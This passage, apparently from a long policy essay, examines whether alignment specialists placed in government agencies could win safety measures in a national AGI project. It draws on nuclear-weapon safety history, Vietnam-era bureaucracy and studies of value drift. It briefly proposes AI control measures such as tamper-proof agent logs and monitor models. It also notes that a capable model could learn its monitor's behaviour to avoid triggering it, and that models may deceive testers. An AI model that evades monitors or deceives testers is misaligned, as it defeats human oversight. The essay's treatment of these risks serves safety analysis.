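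Morton Halperin, Priscilla Clapp and Arnold Kanter catalog the methods officials use to influence one another in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (2006), including control of information, use of the press and selective obedience. An alignment specialist could use several of these methods, along with more routine ones. Whoever writes the first draft of a testing policy chooses its definitions, and busy superiors usually edit a draft instead of starting again. Someone who sets requirements decides what a contractor's model must do before the government accepts it. An official with a budget can pay a second team to repeat a doubtful test, and one with sign-off power can refuse to certify the result. Whoever writes the director's one-page summary decides whether to mention the doubtful result.

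Officials can also resist a decision after it is made. Mannes (2024) applies Halperin's list of maneuvers to President Trump's 2018 order to withdraw American troops from Syria, which Trump only partly achieved. James Jeffrey, a diplomat who handled Syria policy, later said that officials had kept the White House unclear about how many troops remained. A manager could hide a failed safety test in the same way, so safety advocates have good reason to want a project that makes such concealment difficult.

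In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Krasner objected that theories like Allison's make presidents seem controlled by their own staff. Presidents choose the senior officials, decide whose advice to hear, and can overrule an agency on anything they care about enough. This objection applies strongly to an AGI project, which a president would probably follow closely. Mid-level officials would have the most freedom over details that no president has time for, which include much of safety engineering but not the decision whether to postpone a training run.

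### Small rooms

Secrecy helps a mid-level official by excluding most potential opponents from decisions. From 1960, small groups of officers and civilians reviewed the safety of each American nuclear weapon system. William Stevens ran the nuclear safety department at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the weapons' non-nuclear parts. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) judged that only three votes in such a group really counted, one of which belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

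In 1970, some reviewers of the Polaris submarine missile worried that a knowledgeable crew member could launch a missile by tampering with the metal shields around the launch circuits. Two military reviewers dropped the concern after the Navy offered some immediate changes, but Richard Shay, the Atomic Energy Commission's reviewer, carried on alone. He had a formal right to put a minority opinion in the report, and a demonstration showed how easily someone could get through the shield. The Navy eventually had to make changes costing millions of dollars, and Shay got a raise.

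Members filed about 50 minority opinions in the first 15 years, more than 90% of them from the only civilian member. Some only restated old disputes about which agency was in charge, so dissent improved safety less often than the total suggests. But under the rule, a majority couldn't keep an objection out of the report.

Secrecy leaves an official who loses an argument inside the program with few places to take it. Engineers at the weapons laboratories couldn't publish their findings or ask a university to check them. Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's leading advocate of safer weapons, recalled that he hadn't known about many accidents because he had no access to the records. An alignment specialist in a compartmented project might likewise know that one model had deceived its testers without knowing that another team had seen the same thing twice.

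### Bob Peurifoy's sixteen years

In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified records, the bomb did not explode because one switch was in the safe position.

Sandia's engineers later found that older weapons could behave unpredictably in a fire. Heat could char a circuit board until its insulation conducted electricity, so nobody could predict where the current would go. By 1972 they had worked out a safer design, which put a barrier against stray electricity around the parts that fire the weapon. A switch called a strong link kept the barrier closed until the switch received a pattern of pulses that an accident was unlikely to produce. Inside the barrier was a weak link, a component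 that the weapon needed in order to fire. Heat would destroy the weak link before the strong link failed, so a burning bomb would become a dud while the barrier was still closed.

Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973, one level below the vice presidents. He wanted every future weapon to use the new design and the military to refit or retire the old ones. His own superiors were the first to oppose him. At a briefing in February 1974, two vice presidents objected that a refit would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money should go to research.

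Peurifoy and his boss, Glenn Fowler, then briefed the general who ran the AEC's weapons work, without result. In November, Fowler put their concerns in a letter. He recommended refitting or retiring seven types of weapon and replacing four more. He also wanted the secretary of defense to be told about the risk in the meantime. Officials responded mostly by ordering studies.

Sandia's staff also showed visitors weapon parts that they had burned and crushed. Donald Cotter, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon to the weapons program, reacted so angrily to the exhibit that his comments "defied reason", Stevens writes. Cotter had once worked at Sandia, where he championed earlier safety devices. His reaction suggests that an expert who has supported safety work in the past may not do so in a senior post.

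Peurifoy had much more success with new weapons than with old ones. Eric Schlosser reports in *Command and Control* (2013) that Peurifoy refused to sign Sandia's release of any new weapon that lacked the safety devices, and the weapon couldn't enter service without his signature. The first bomb with the full system entered service within about three years of Fowler's letter. Peurifoy had no such power over weapons the military already had. Sandia's staff had briefed some 5,000 people by 1990, while bombers on alert continued to carry an old short-range missile, the SRAM-A.

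The deadlock ended partly through luck. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in April 1989, heard Peurifoy's briefing, and asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problem. Watkins didn't, so Glenn offered to raise it with him. When Watkins later arranged a briefing, Peurifoy's superiors at first wouldn't approve his travel. Officials also resisted mentioning the missile in an annual report on weapon safety for the President. The Washington Post exposed the dispute in May 1990. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert in June and made the ban permanent in December.

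Most of this account comes from Peurifoy's side. The National Security Archive notes that a complete history would need more on the views of the military and other agencies. The Air Force argued that it had improved its firefighting and would soon retire the weapons anyway. Refitting thousands of bombs would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Cold War was ending by 1990, so Cheney gave up less than a defense secretary would have in 1975.

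Even an installed safety switch could be useless. The Air Force kept one of the new bomb types on alert under F-4 fighters, which were too old to send the coded pulses in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send them at the last practical moment. The Air Force instead bypassed the switch during loading, so the aircraft stood on alert without one of the bomb's two protections against an accidental nuclear explosion.

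### A quicker victory

Stevens got a faster result in 1972, when he was only a department manager. A review committee had found that the Army's anti-missile system, Safeguard, didn't meet the safety standard, and the Army appealed to Carl Walske, the senior Pentagon official for atomic energy. Walske had set that standard four years earlier, requiring less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in any accident.

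The Army's briefing officer presented a weaker figure, which Walske disliked. Stevens told Walske that nobody could predict how the hardware would behave in an accident, and Walske ordered a special investigation. Jack Hickman, an analyst on Stevens's staff, found that a single electrical fault could fire the launch circuits of one of the missiles. The program corrected that flaw in time for deployment. For problems it couldn't correct, a new rule kept the warhead disconnected until the crew was about to lower the missile into its silo.

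Stevens had no more evidence than Peurifoy had two years later. But the committee's finding threatened the schedule of a program that mattered in arms talks with the Soviet Union, so the Army couldn't ignore it. Stevens was also appealing to the man who had written the standard.

### Who put the locks on nuclear weapons?

In October 1958 Fred Iklé was an analyst at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force. His paper *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958) recommended putting locks on the weapons, adding more sensors to keep them from firing at the wrong time, and always having two people in charge of critical controls. According to Iklé's later account, reproduced in the blog post *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), General Curtis LeMay heard about the study and ordered the Air Force to carry out every recommendation.

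That account is incomplete, at least for the locks. Stevens traces them to a routine briefing in 1960, when two Sandia engineers showed Harold Agnew of Los Alamos a coded switch they had developed for another purpose. Agnew then traveled to Europe as an adviser to a congressional committee worried about who really controlled American weapons on allied bases. He realized that the switch could keep a weapon unusable until someone sent the code.

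Officers who saw a prototype that fall considered it redundant, according to Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link*. The services later insisted on renaming the lock from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link, which sounded less restrictive. But Kennedy shared the committee's worry. The National Security Archive reports that he and his national security adviser stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way, which gave the military a strong reason to cooperate. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all the weapons in NATO commands (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

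The engineers' idea thus became national policy about 18 months after Agnew's trip. But Schlosser writes that the Air Force's bomber command for almost 20 years resisted locks on the weapons carried by America's own strategic bombers, which is hard to reconcile with Iklé's memory of LeMay.

Iklé worked at a think tank and Agnew at a laboratory, so neither was a mid-level official, but both had clearances and access to powerful people. The engineers had already built a working device when a president needed one. An alignment researcher could do the same from a frontier lab or a nonprofit, as long as someone in the project knew whom to ask.

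### Autonomous weapons, drone footage and ThinThread

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons shows what a good drafter can do. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger on the defense secretary's civilian policy staff, led the working group that wrote it, and Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed it in November 2012. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve some kinds of weapon before development and again before use.

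The directive lasted, and the Pentagon reissued an updated version in 2023. But it didn't ban any weapon, "appropriate" is a flexible word, and the deputy secretary could waive the senior review for urgent military need. The leaders of a crash program could easily claim urgency. A drafter who wanted a similar rule to bind an AGI project would need to push hardest to limit the waiver.

Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, changed the same department much faster. He led Project Maven, which Deputy Secretary Robert Work created in April 2017 to get commercial AI into military use. Its first job was to pick out objects in drone footage, and troops were using its software by the end of that year. Google let its contract lapse after thousands of its employees protested in 2018, but other companies continued the work. Cukor had Work's backing, and many of his superiors also wanted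 to move fast. A colonel trying to slow Maven down would probably have had much less support.

In the late 1990s, experienced technical staff at the NSA, including William Binney, built a surveillance program called ThinThread. It was cheap, and it encrypted the identities of Americans whose communications it collected. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, preferred Trailblazer, a much larger program that relied on contractors. ThinThread's backers had an ally on the staff of the House intelligence committee, but she couldn't overrule Hayden.

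Binney left in October 2001. The next year, he and several others complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. The NSA eventually abandoned Trailblazer after spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In 2007, FBI agents investigating a leak searched the homes of several of the people who had complained.

Hayden has maintained that ThinThread couldn't handle the volume of data the agency needed to process, and Trailblazer's failure doesn't prove him wrong. Still, the case shows that a working prototype may not be enough to get a program adopted. ThinThread competed with the program Hayden had chosen, so adopting it would have required him to admit a mistake. Sandia's switches, by contrast, could go into weapons that the military was buying anyway.

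### Why some officials won

Peurifoy made the same technical argument about new weapons and old ones. He won on the new ones within a few years because he could withhold his signature. For the old ones he needed an ally in the cabinet, and he didn't get one until 1989. Formal power seems to have mattered more than persuasion, though new weapons were also cheaper to change.

A fix that leaves the mission intact is much easier to get approved. William Odom, an Army officer on President Carter's National Security Council staff, advised canceling the option to launch American missiles while an enemy attack was still on its way. He made a good military argument, that the explosions could destroy American missiles arriving in a later strike. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that the government disregarded his advice. Odom wanted to remove an option from the war plan, which could not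 be done by adding a switch.

Accidents help officials make changes, but mainly when the damage is visible. After two B-52 crashes scattered plutonium in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the Pentagon stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air and adopted Walske's numerical standard. In 1980 another B-52 caught fire in North Dakota with nuclear weapons aboard, but the wind happened to blow the flames away from them, and the SRAM-A stayed on alert for another ten years.

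These cases probably make mid-level officials look more powerful than they are. People who succeed write histories and get credit from journalists, while someone who raised a concern in a classified meeting and then gave up leaves no public record. Several people can also easily get credit for the same change, as the competing stories about the locks show. ThinThread is known mostly because its supporters ended up in a public fight with the government. An uncountable number of engineers wrote one memo and went back to work, and they may have far outnumbered those who persisted like Peurifoy.

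### Which alignment measures resemble a better switch?

Some safety measures that a specialist might propose for an AGI project would have very little downside, but others would delay the project or require it to give up a useful capability.

| Measure | What the project gives up | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve any copying of the model | A little convenience | Iklé's two-person rule |
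| AI agents can't alter the logs of their actions | Some engineering time | Safety switches in new bombs |
| A separate model checks the agents' work | Some computing power | Safety switches in new bombs |
| A new model stays off important networks until testing ends | Weeks of useful work | Safeguard's disconnected warheads |
| The project withdraws a model that has deceived its users | A tool people rely on | The SRAM-A |
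| Training stops until there is a convincing safety case | Months, and perhaps the lead over China | Odom's advice on launching under attack |

A mid-level official would have a reasonable chance with the first three measures, especially before the project chose its software. Someone who writes purchasing requirements could turn the June 2026 memorandum's demand for "steerable, and controllable" AI into tests, much as Walske expressed "safe" as a number.

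The comparison with bombs makes the cheap measures look more effective than they are. A strong link works because a fire doesn't adapt to get past it, but a capable model might work out how its monitor behaves and avoid triggering it. A log or a second model can therefore reduce the danger without coming close to removing it. Sandia could also burn a real circuit board and show a general the result. An alignment researcher can show a general that today's model misbehaves in a test, but the general may reply that the next one will be better, and the researcher can't test a model that doesn't exist yet.

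If nobody knows how to align the next model, stopping may be the only measure that helps, but it is also the one a mid-level official is least likely to get. Peurifoy's patience wouldn't be much use in a project that lasted two or three years.

An expert who arrives early may therefore gain the most by asking for formal procedures, such as a required signature on each major training run, a right to attach a dissent that the project's leaders can't remove, and access to someone senior who isn't responsible for the schedule. These would take almost no effort to set up on the first day, and they would suit the kind of review board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed. Shay and Stevens got results within a few years because they had such rights before they needed them.

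As a rough judgment, an alignment specialist with no formal power would have about an even chance of getting a safeguard that takes little time or money adopted within a year, but might have only a 5% chance of delaying a major training run by three months against the leaders' wishes. If the run required the specialist's signature and the specialist had a powerful ally outside the project, that chance might rise to perhaps 25%. It wouldn't be much higher, because the leaders could replace the specialist with someone willing to sign, and a specialist who knows that may keep quiet to stay on the project.

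## Do national security agencies change the values of people who join them?

An alignment specialist who keeps quiet to stay on a project can look exactly like one who has stopped caring about alignment, or like someone who never cared much and was hired partly for that reason. The difference matters because the case for early placement assumes that people will keep their original aims for years while they wait for a project to start.

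Members of an organization gradually adopt its habits, language and aims, a process called socialization. This can lead to value drift, a lasting change in what a person cares about, away from the aims they had when they took the job. The best evidence comes from studies of police officers, welfare caseworkers, conscripts and people who planned wars or designed nuclear weapons. It suggests that a new job quickly changes how people talk and what they notice, but often doesn't change their motives. None of these studies followed AI safety specialists.

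### Who gets in, and who stays

An agency can seem to have changed its recruits' values when it has only attracted people who already agreed with it. Suppose 100 alignment researchers consider joining, of whom 30 favor a fast government project and 70 oppose it. If half of the supporters and a tenth of the opponents join, the agency gets 15 supporters and seven opponents. Support is then 68% among the recruits, compared with 30% among all 100 researchers, even though nobody has changed their mind.

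The political scientist Zachary Oberfield followed a group of new police officers for ten years, surveying their attitudes, identities and motivations. He found little evidence that the department had radically changed them, or that officers left mainly because they fit in poorly. Because police socialization is unusually intense, he concluded that whom a public agency recruits may matter more than how it socializes them.

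This is encouraging for the placement argument, but most people who join the police presumably want to do police work, so the department had little reason to change their aims. An alignment specialist who joins the NSA to slow down a future project would be under more pressure to change their aims, because those aims might conflict with the agency's.

Armies also attract particular kinds of people. Germany used to let young men choose civilian service over military service, and *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (2012), by the psychologist Joshua Jackson and his colleagues, compared the two groups. It found that boys who were less agreeable, less anxious and less open to new experiences while still at school were more likely to enter the military.

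Selection continues after people are hired. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes this in the State Department and the White House, where Thomson was an East Asia specialist from 1961 to 1966. The State Department's Far East bureau had lost its best China experts in the anti-communist purges of the 1950s, and most of those who remained supported the policy of isolating China. Later, as the Vietnam War grew, energetic "can-do guys" replaced specialists who had become pessimistic about it. The head of an AGI project could get a compliant safety team in the same way, without changing anyone's values.

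### How a job changes people

Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960) studied five rangers to find out how the US Forest Service got its rangers to follow its policies when they worked far from headquarters, among ranchers and loggers who wanted favors. The Service gave rangers detailed manuals that prescribed many of their decisions, sent inspectors to check their work, and moved them often so that they became attached to the Service instead of to any one town. Most rangers ended up wanting to do what the Service wanted, but Kaufman didn't measure their views before they joined, so he couldn't tell how much of this agreement they had brought with them.

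*Police Socialization*, an older MIT study, followed recruits in a large urban police department from the start. It described their socialization as "speedy and powerful". The recruits learned to "lay low" and became less committed to the job, although they remained more committed than people in several other occupations.

That need not contradict Oberfield's findings, because new officers can quickly learn how to stay out of trouble without changing what they want from the job. In earlier work that supports this reading, Oberfield surveyed police officers and welfare caseworkers five times in their first two years. According to Allegra Laboratory's *Becoming Bureaucrats*, a review of his book, they mostly kept their original motives but developed new identities that depended on their dealings with the public. *Rule Following and Discretion at Government's Frontlines*, an article from the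 same research, reports that many of them changed how strictly they followed rules with citizens. An alignment specialist might likewise still want safe AI after two years at an agency but have become someone who waits for permission.

Jackson's team measured the effect of nine months of military service by matching 241 soldiers with 628 civilians whose personalities had been similar beforehand. *Be all you can be* (Fradera, 2012) reports that two years later both groups had become more agreeable, as young adults usually do, but the soldiers' agreeableness had risen about a third less (0.21 standard deviations against 0.32). The groups didn't differ in how their other traits changed. The difference in agreeableness was still there five years after training.

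The effect is small, and agreeableness is a personality trait, not a moral aim. Becoming less agreeable might even help an alignment specialist, who may have to tell a general that he is wrong. It is more worrying that nine months of service made a difference that lasted for years.

Nuclear weapons scientists are a closer comparison. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had been an anti-nuclear activist, moved to Livermore in 1987 and lived among the laboratory's staff for about two years. He later told the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that he had expected to find Reagan Republicans. Many of the scientists were Democrats, and some had marched against the Vietnam War. One said he could never work on conventional weapons because it would be immoral, but he was comfortable designing nuclear ones because he was convinced that nobody would ever use them.

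That scientist still objected to killing, but a belief about deterrence made his work compatible with that objection. An alignment specialist could similarly keep helping to train dangerous models if they became convinced that the project's leaders would stop in time.

In Gusterson's account, summarized in MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), daily work at Livermore made scientists more confident that competent people could control nuclear weapons, and each successful test added to that confidence. Most of the scientists he talked to mentioned the human effects of their bombs only in passing. One man was so frightened by seeing an above-ground explosion that he eventually gave up weapons work. But Gusterson met most of these people long after they took the job, so some may have been confident from the beginning.

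Gusterson's own views changed too. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* dates the change to a high school debate at which a weapons scientist impressed him, three years before he moved to Livermore. Yet in 2008 he still accused the United States of ignoring its promise to work toward disarmament. He had come to like the scientists without adopting their opinions, but unlike the laboratory's employees, he had no career there to protect.

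### Learning the language

Carol Cohn, an academic who opposed nuclear weapons policy, attended a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy in 1984 and then spent a year observing experts in the field at a university center. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), she wrote that she enjoyed the acronyms and the feeling of being an insider, and that nuclear war frightened her less the more she used the experts' language.

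Cohn tried asking her questions in ordinary English, but the men treated her as ignorant, so she went back to the jargon. The jargon had no word for peace. The nearest term was "strategic stability", which referred to a balance of weapons. Although she had firmly resolved to remember what the words stood for, she found she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn.

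Thomson had noticed something similar in 1964, when officials were discussing how heavily to bomb Vietnam. An assistant secretary of state suggested that the orchestration should be "mainly violins, but with periodic touches of brass". When Thomson returned to teaching, he was shocked to realize that the students in front of him might become numbers on the planners' charts.

Cohn and Thomson both went on to write famous criticisms of the worlds they had left, so their values evidently survived. But while they were there, they thought less often about the consequences of the work. The same change could do harm in an AGI project. A specialist who has spent a year calling a model's deception an "evaluation anomaly" may be slower to ask for a pause, even if they would answer a survey about AI risk the same way as before.

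### Staying quiet to stay effective

Thomson thought many officials who doubted the Vietnam War kept their doubts but stopped voicing them. He called this the "effectiveness" trap. An official gives in on today's decision to have influence over a later one, and the same reasoning applies the next time. Staying is easy to justify because resigning would end even a small chance of doing some good.

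Officials who did speak up could also become harmless. George Ball, the under secretary of state, was regularly invited to argue against the war, but the escalation continued. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had done his duty and that the others felt they had given him a fair hearing. Thomson's boss at the White House called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed the sense of acceptance.

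The government also used its doubters to reassure critics. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had dealt with the region since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations for the war. Thomson prepared a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and argued unsuccessfully for adding a question mark to the title. An AGI project could easily give a well-known alignment researcher similar work, such as reassuring former colleagues about the project.

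An official's public statements are poor evidence of what they believe. In 1967 the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg heard Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification program in Vietnam, speak with great confidence about the war. Ellsberg asked him in private whether he believed what he had said. Komer implied that he didn't, putting his head in his hands and asking whether Ellsberg thought he was crazy.

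Staying silent in this way isn't value drift, and in principle the person can speak up as soon as something important enough happens. But they have to recognize when that is, and there may never be an obvious moment in a project where every training run is slightly more dangerous than the last.

Ball's case also shows why nuclear weapon reviewers' formal rights were so valuable. He had a standing invitation to disagree, but nobody had to answer him. The reviewer Richard Shay, by contrast, could put his objection to the Polaris launch circuits in the official report, and the Navy eventually had to deal with it.

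### What secrecy adds

In late 1968 Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger, soon to be President Nixon's national security adviser, about the clearances he would receive. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir. Ellsberg predicted that Kissinger would first be exhilarated, then feel like a fool for having written about subjects without the secret information on them. After about two weeks, he said, Kissinger would start to think that everyone who lacked the information was a fool.

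It would take him two or three years to learn that secret information is often wrong too. By then he would have trouble learning from anyone without the same access, because he would keep wondering, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said that people eventually find this so tiring that they stop listening. He had seen it happen to his superiors and to himself.

The memoir is Ellsberg's own account, published more than 30 years later, and The Nation's *Who Will Tell the People?* cautions that his understanding of his relations with others is open to question. But experiments support part of the warning. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information. In a second experiment, people judged government documents to be better when the documents were secret.

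The National Intelligence University (2023) found that intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified information to open sources, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. This would be a particular problem for alignment specialists, because much of the research they need is public. They could also lose touch with unpublished work at the labs, where researchers use new models months before anyone else. A specialist who fell behind might give bad advice despite good intentions, and outsiders could mistake this for a change in values.

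Cleared work also makes it hard to ask a friend for advice. A university researcher who suspects that their employer is rationalizing a bad decision can describe it to someone with no stake in it, but a researcher on a secret project can share the details only with other insiders. Livermore staff couldn't discuss their work even at home, and one scientist's wife first learned what his project was when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson.

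The rules also discourage some friendships. People with clearances must report foreign travel and close contacts with foreigners, who could make up half of an alignment researcher's friends. Gusterson found that Livermore scientists restricted their own behavior more than the rules required, for example by avoiding meetings of peace activists.

Officials can also test their opinions by writing in public, but prepublication review makes this slower and riskier. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it, although the government hadn't argued that the book revealed secrets. An official who expects a long review may not write the essay in which they would have noticed that their views had changed.

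Finally, someone whose job requires a clearance can lose both at once, and secret work is hard to show to another employer. This gives people more reason to stay quiet than to change their beliefs, but acting against their beliefs is uncomfortable, and changing them may be easier than changing jobs.

### How to tell learning from drift

Some recruits will change their minds because they were wrong. A specialist might join believing, with the support of public evidence, that China isn't racing to build AGI, and then read convincing intelligence that it is. Another might discover that their plan for pausing training would fail because nobody had the authority to carry it out. Either would be wrong to ignore what they learned for the sake of integrity.

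Access to secrets can also turn people against an agency's policy. Ellsberg helped plan the Vietnam War at the Pentagon before he leaked a secret history of the war and became one of its best-known opponents.

Before joining, a specialist could write down what would change their mind. For example, they might accept shorter safety tests if a rival project were less than six months behind. If they later support shorter tests because they learn that a rival is that close, they have probably learned something. If they can't point to any finding that would have persuaded them earlier, they have more reason to worry that the agency has changed their values. The list can't cover every surprise, so it should prompt some thought but not settle the question.

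They could also ask themselves whether they would go back to their old view if the new information turned out to be false. If the report was wrong and the rival is two years behind, someone who had learned from the report would want the longer tests again. If they instead found new reasons to keep the shorter ones, they were probably never relying on the report.

Over several years, good evidence should sometimes lead a specialist to conclusions that make their job harder, such as that a colleague's favorite safeguard doesn't work or that the foreign threat is exaggerated. If every change of mind has brought them closer to their boss's position, they have probably absorbed some of their new views from the people around them.

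Friends without clearance can't apply these tests properly because they can't see the evidence. They can only look for indirect signs, such as whether the specialist still takes positions that work against their own interests. A cleared person in another agency could apply the tests if the project's managers admitted them to the right compartment.

As a rough guess from these other professions, perhaps one in five alignment specialists who spent five years in an agency would lose some of their commitment to safety without evidence that justified the change. Perhaps half would at some point keep quiet about something important to protect their position. The second problem is more common but easier to fix, because those people still know what they would say if it were safe.

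### Do the proposed safeguards work?

A written commitment is the easiest safeguard, but it may not be enough. Cohn resolved to keep human lives in mind and still forgot them. Colleen Larkin, a nuclear scholar, had an even clearer warning, because she read Cohn's article as an undergraduate in 2016, before she had learned the jargon herself. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025), she admits that she later caught herself feeling frustrated with outsiders who recoiled from it.

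The warning may still have helped Larkin notice what was happening to her, and a written commitment could do the same for an alignment specialist. But people who change without noticing don't write essays about it, so these two accounts probably make warnings look more useful than they are. The commitment should be personal rather than a pledge to an outside group, because an investigator could reasonably ask whether someone who had signed such a pledge would put the group's wishes ahead of the government's.

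Joining an agency alongside a few like-minded colleagues has better experimental support, though from a very artificial setting. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a quarter as often if one other person gave the right answer. An ally might also make it easier to object in a meeting.

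But allies offer only partial protection. Larkin's class at a women's college made what she calls a covenant not to let the masculine world of nuclear strategy intimidate them, and she still absorbed its habits of thought. In a secret project, compartments might also keep allies from discussing the decisions they most needed each other's opinions on. And colleagues could come to see a close group of safety specialists as a faction with its own agenda.

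The evidence on fixed terms is mixed. Thomson thought fatigue was one of the most underrated causes of bad policy. Many of the officials responsible for Vietnam had been in their jobs for four to seven years, and he believed they had lost the fresh thinking of their first year or two. Returning to university life also restored his own sense of what the war meant. His account supports leaving after about four years.

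Very short terms have other problems. If Ellsberg was right that people need two or three years to learn the limits of secret information, a two-year fellow would leave just as they were becoming less credulous. Frequent turnover also makes an organization lose what its staff have learned. Tran Ngoc Chau, a South Vietnamese politician, complained to Ellsberg that the Americans kept fighting the first year of the war over again.

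A term of three or four years might be a reasonable compromise, but a specialist who left on schedule could miss the start of a project. Several specialists with staggered terms could cover a longer period, if the agency agreed to keep replacing them. Moving specialists to other posts in the same agency wouldn't have the same effect as ending their terms. The Forest Service's transfers made rangers more dependent on the Service, because it was the one part of their lives that stayed the same.

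Savings would make it easier to refuse an order or resign, especially for someone with a family and a mortgage, but they may help less than people expect. Thomson saw wealthy, famous officials stay silent because they were afraid of losing their connection with power, which savings can't replace.

Having a good job to go to might help more. Thomson suspected that American officials were less willing to resign in protest than ministers in a parliamentary system, who can go back to being ordinary members of parliament. A university or safety organization could promise an alignment specialist a post to return to, with interesting work and colleagues whose respect they valued. Ellsberg had something like this in 1967, when he chose to return to RAND instead of the Pentagon so he could criticize the war to officials in any department without contradicting a boss. He kept his clearances, and people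 in government still listened to him.

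## Does preparing for a government project make one more likely?

Quietly placing a few hundred alignment specialists in national security agencies would probably do little to bring on a government AGI project, while campaigning publicly for one could do considerably more. Critics of early placement don't always distinguish the two. They also tend to combine three complaints: that the plan assumes there will be a government project, that it brings the project closer, and that it makes the project look respectable. The first and third can be true without the second. Buying flood insurance doesn't cause floods, and a famous scientist can lend respectability to a program that would have gone ahead anyway.

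### When AI becomes a matter of national survival

The worry draws on securitization theory, which the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), someone with authority tells an audience that a thing they value, called the referent object, is in mortal danger. If the audience agrees, leaders can then act in ways that normal politics would rule out, such as working in secret or ignoring the usual procedures.

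The threat may or may not be real. The government collected the whole country's phone records in response to terrorism, which kills far fewer Americans than heart disease does.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers to everyone. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, an obituary, reprints the abstract of his dissertation. In his theory, the view that a technology threatens humanity competes for leaders' attention with the view that a rival country threatens their nation. The great powers have some room to agree on restraint if they see the technology as a threat to humanity. If they focus on the threat from rivals instead, they fear each other more than the technology, and each puts its own power first.

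Sears studied attempts to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the treaty banning biological weapons, and AI since 2014. He thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had influence over the state, and what leaders believed about the threat. Alignment specialists inside an agency might affect the last two. But three cases are too few to establish much, and the biological weapons treaty is a questionable example of success. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons program in history, partly because its leaders assumed the Americans were cheating too.

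Soon after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a critic from the AI safety community used Sears's theory to argue that the essays were dangerous. The critic counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity", and argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to cause the project he predicted, because a government that thinks its survival depends on AGI will race even if nobody is racing against it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also classify the essays as national securitization, with China as the main threat and the "free world" as what needs protecting.

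Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a lead and then use part of it for safety work. The critic's best point is that supporters of a project would have to convince the country that it couldn't survive falling behind in order to get the money and legal powers they need. A year or two later, they would have to convince the same people that it was safe to slow down. Presidents and generals can change their minds, but this plan relies on their doing so when the race is most frightening.

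The critic is less convincing when treating word choice as decisive, because military and economic incentives may matter as much. An intelligence agency will be interested in a model that can find weaknesses in classified networks within hours, however people describe it.

### Taking a project for granted

Most of the special value of early placement depends on there being a government project. This is a weak objection by itself, because people often prepare for things that probably won't happen, and a 15% chance of a project by the end of 2028 is high enough to justify some preparation.

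Treating the 15% chance of a government project as a certainty leads people to help create a danger that would most likely never have arisen. Aschenbrenner reasoned that if a project is inevitable, it had better start early, which is sensible if the project really is inevitable. Assuming inevitability also makes alternatives look like a waste of time, and the critic complained that Aschenbrenner dismissed pausing AI development in a few words.

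A person can expect a state project and still work against a race. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* assumes that governments will take control of AGI development, but proposes that they publish their alignment methods, including code and tests. A rival that used these methods would be less likely to lose control of its models, and the methods wouldn't help it train bigger ones. The essay acknowledges that some methods also make models more capable, and suggests withholding the relevant details. That exception could be large, since one of the best-known alignment techniques, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also helped make chatbots a successful product. Governments could still share plenty, such as tests for deception.

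### How placement could bring a project closer

A supply of cleared experts might make a project easier to launch. This is plausible for most kinds of expert, but a shortage of alignment specialists in government would probably not delay a president who wanted to beat China. The USCC recommended a crash program without saying who would be responsible for alignment. The supply of these specialists would matter more if models stopped following instructions well enough to be useful, though most of the researchers who could fix that would probably come from the labs.

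Recruits may also have to argue for safety in terms of national advantage. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 American texts about AI by marking passages on themes such as regulation and militarization. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, militarization accounted for about 11% of the marked passages and regulation for 3%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization accounted for under 2% and regulation for 20%. The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times.

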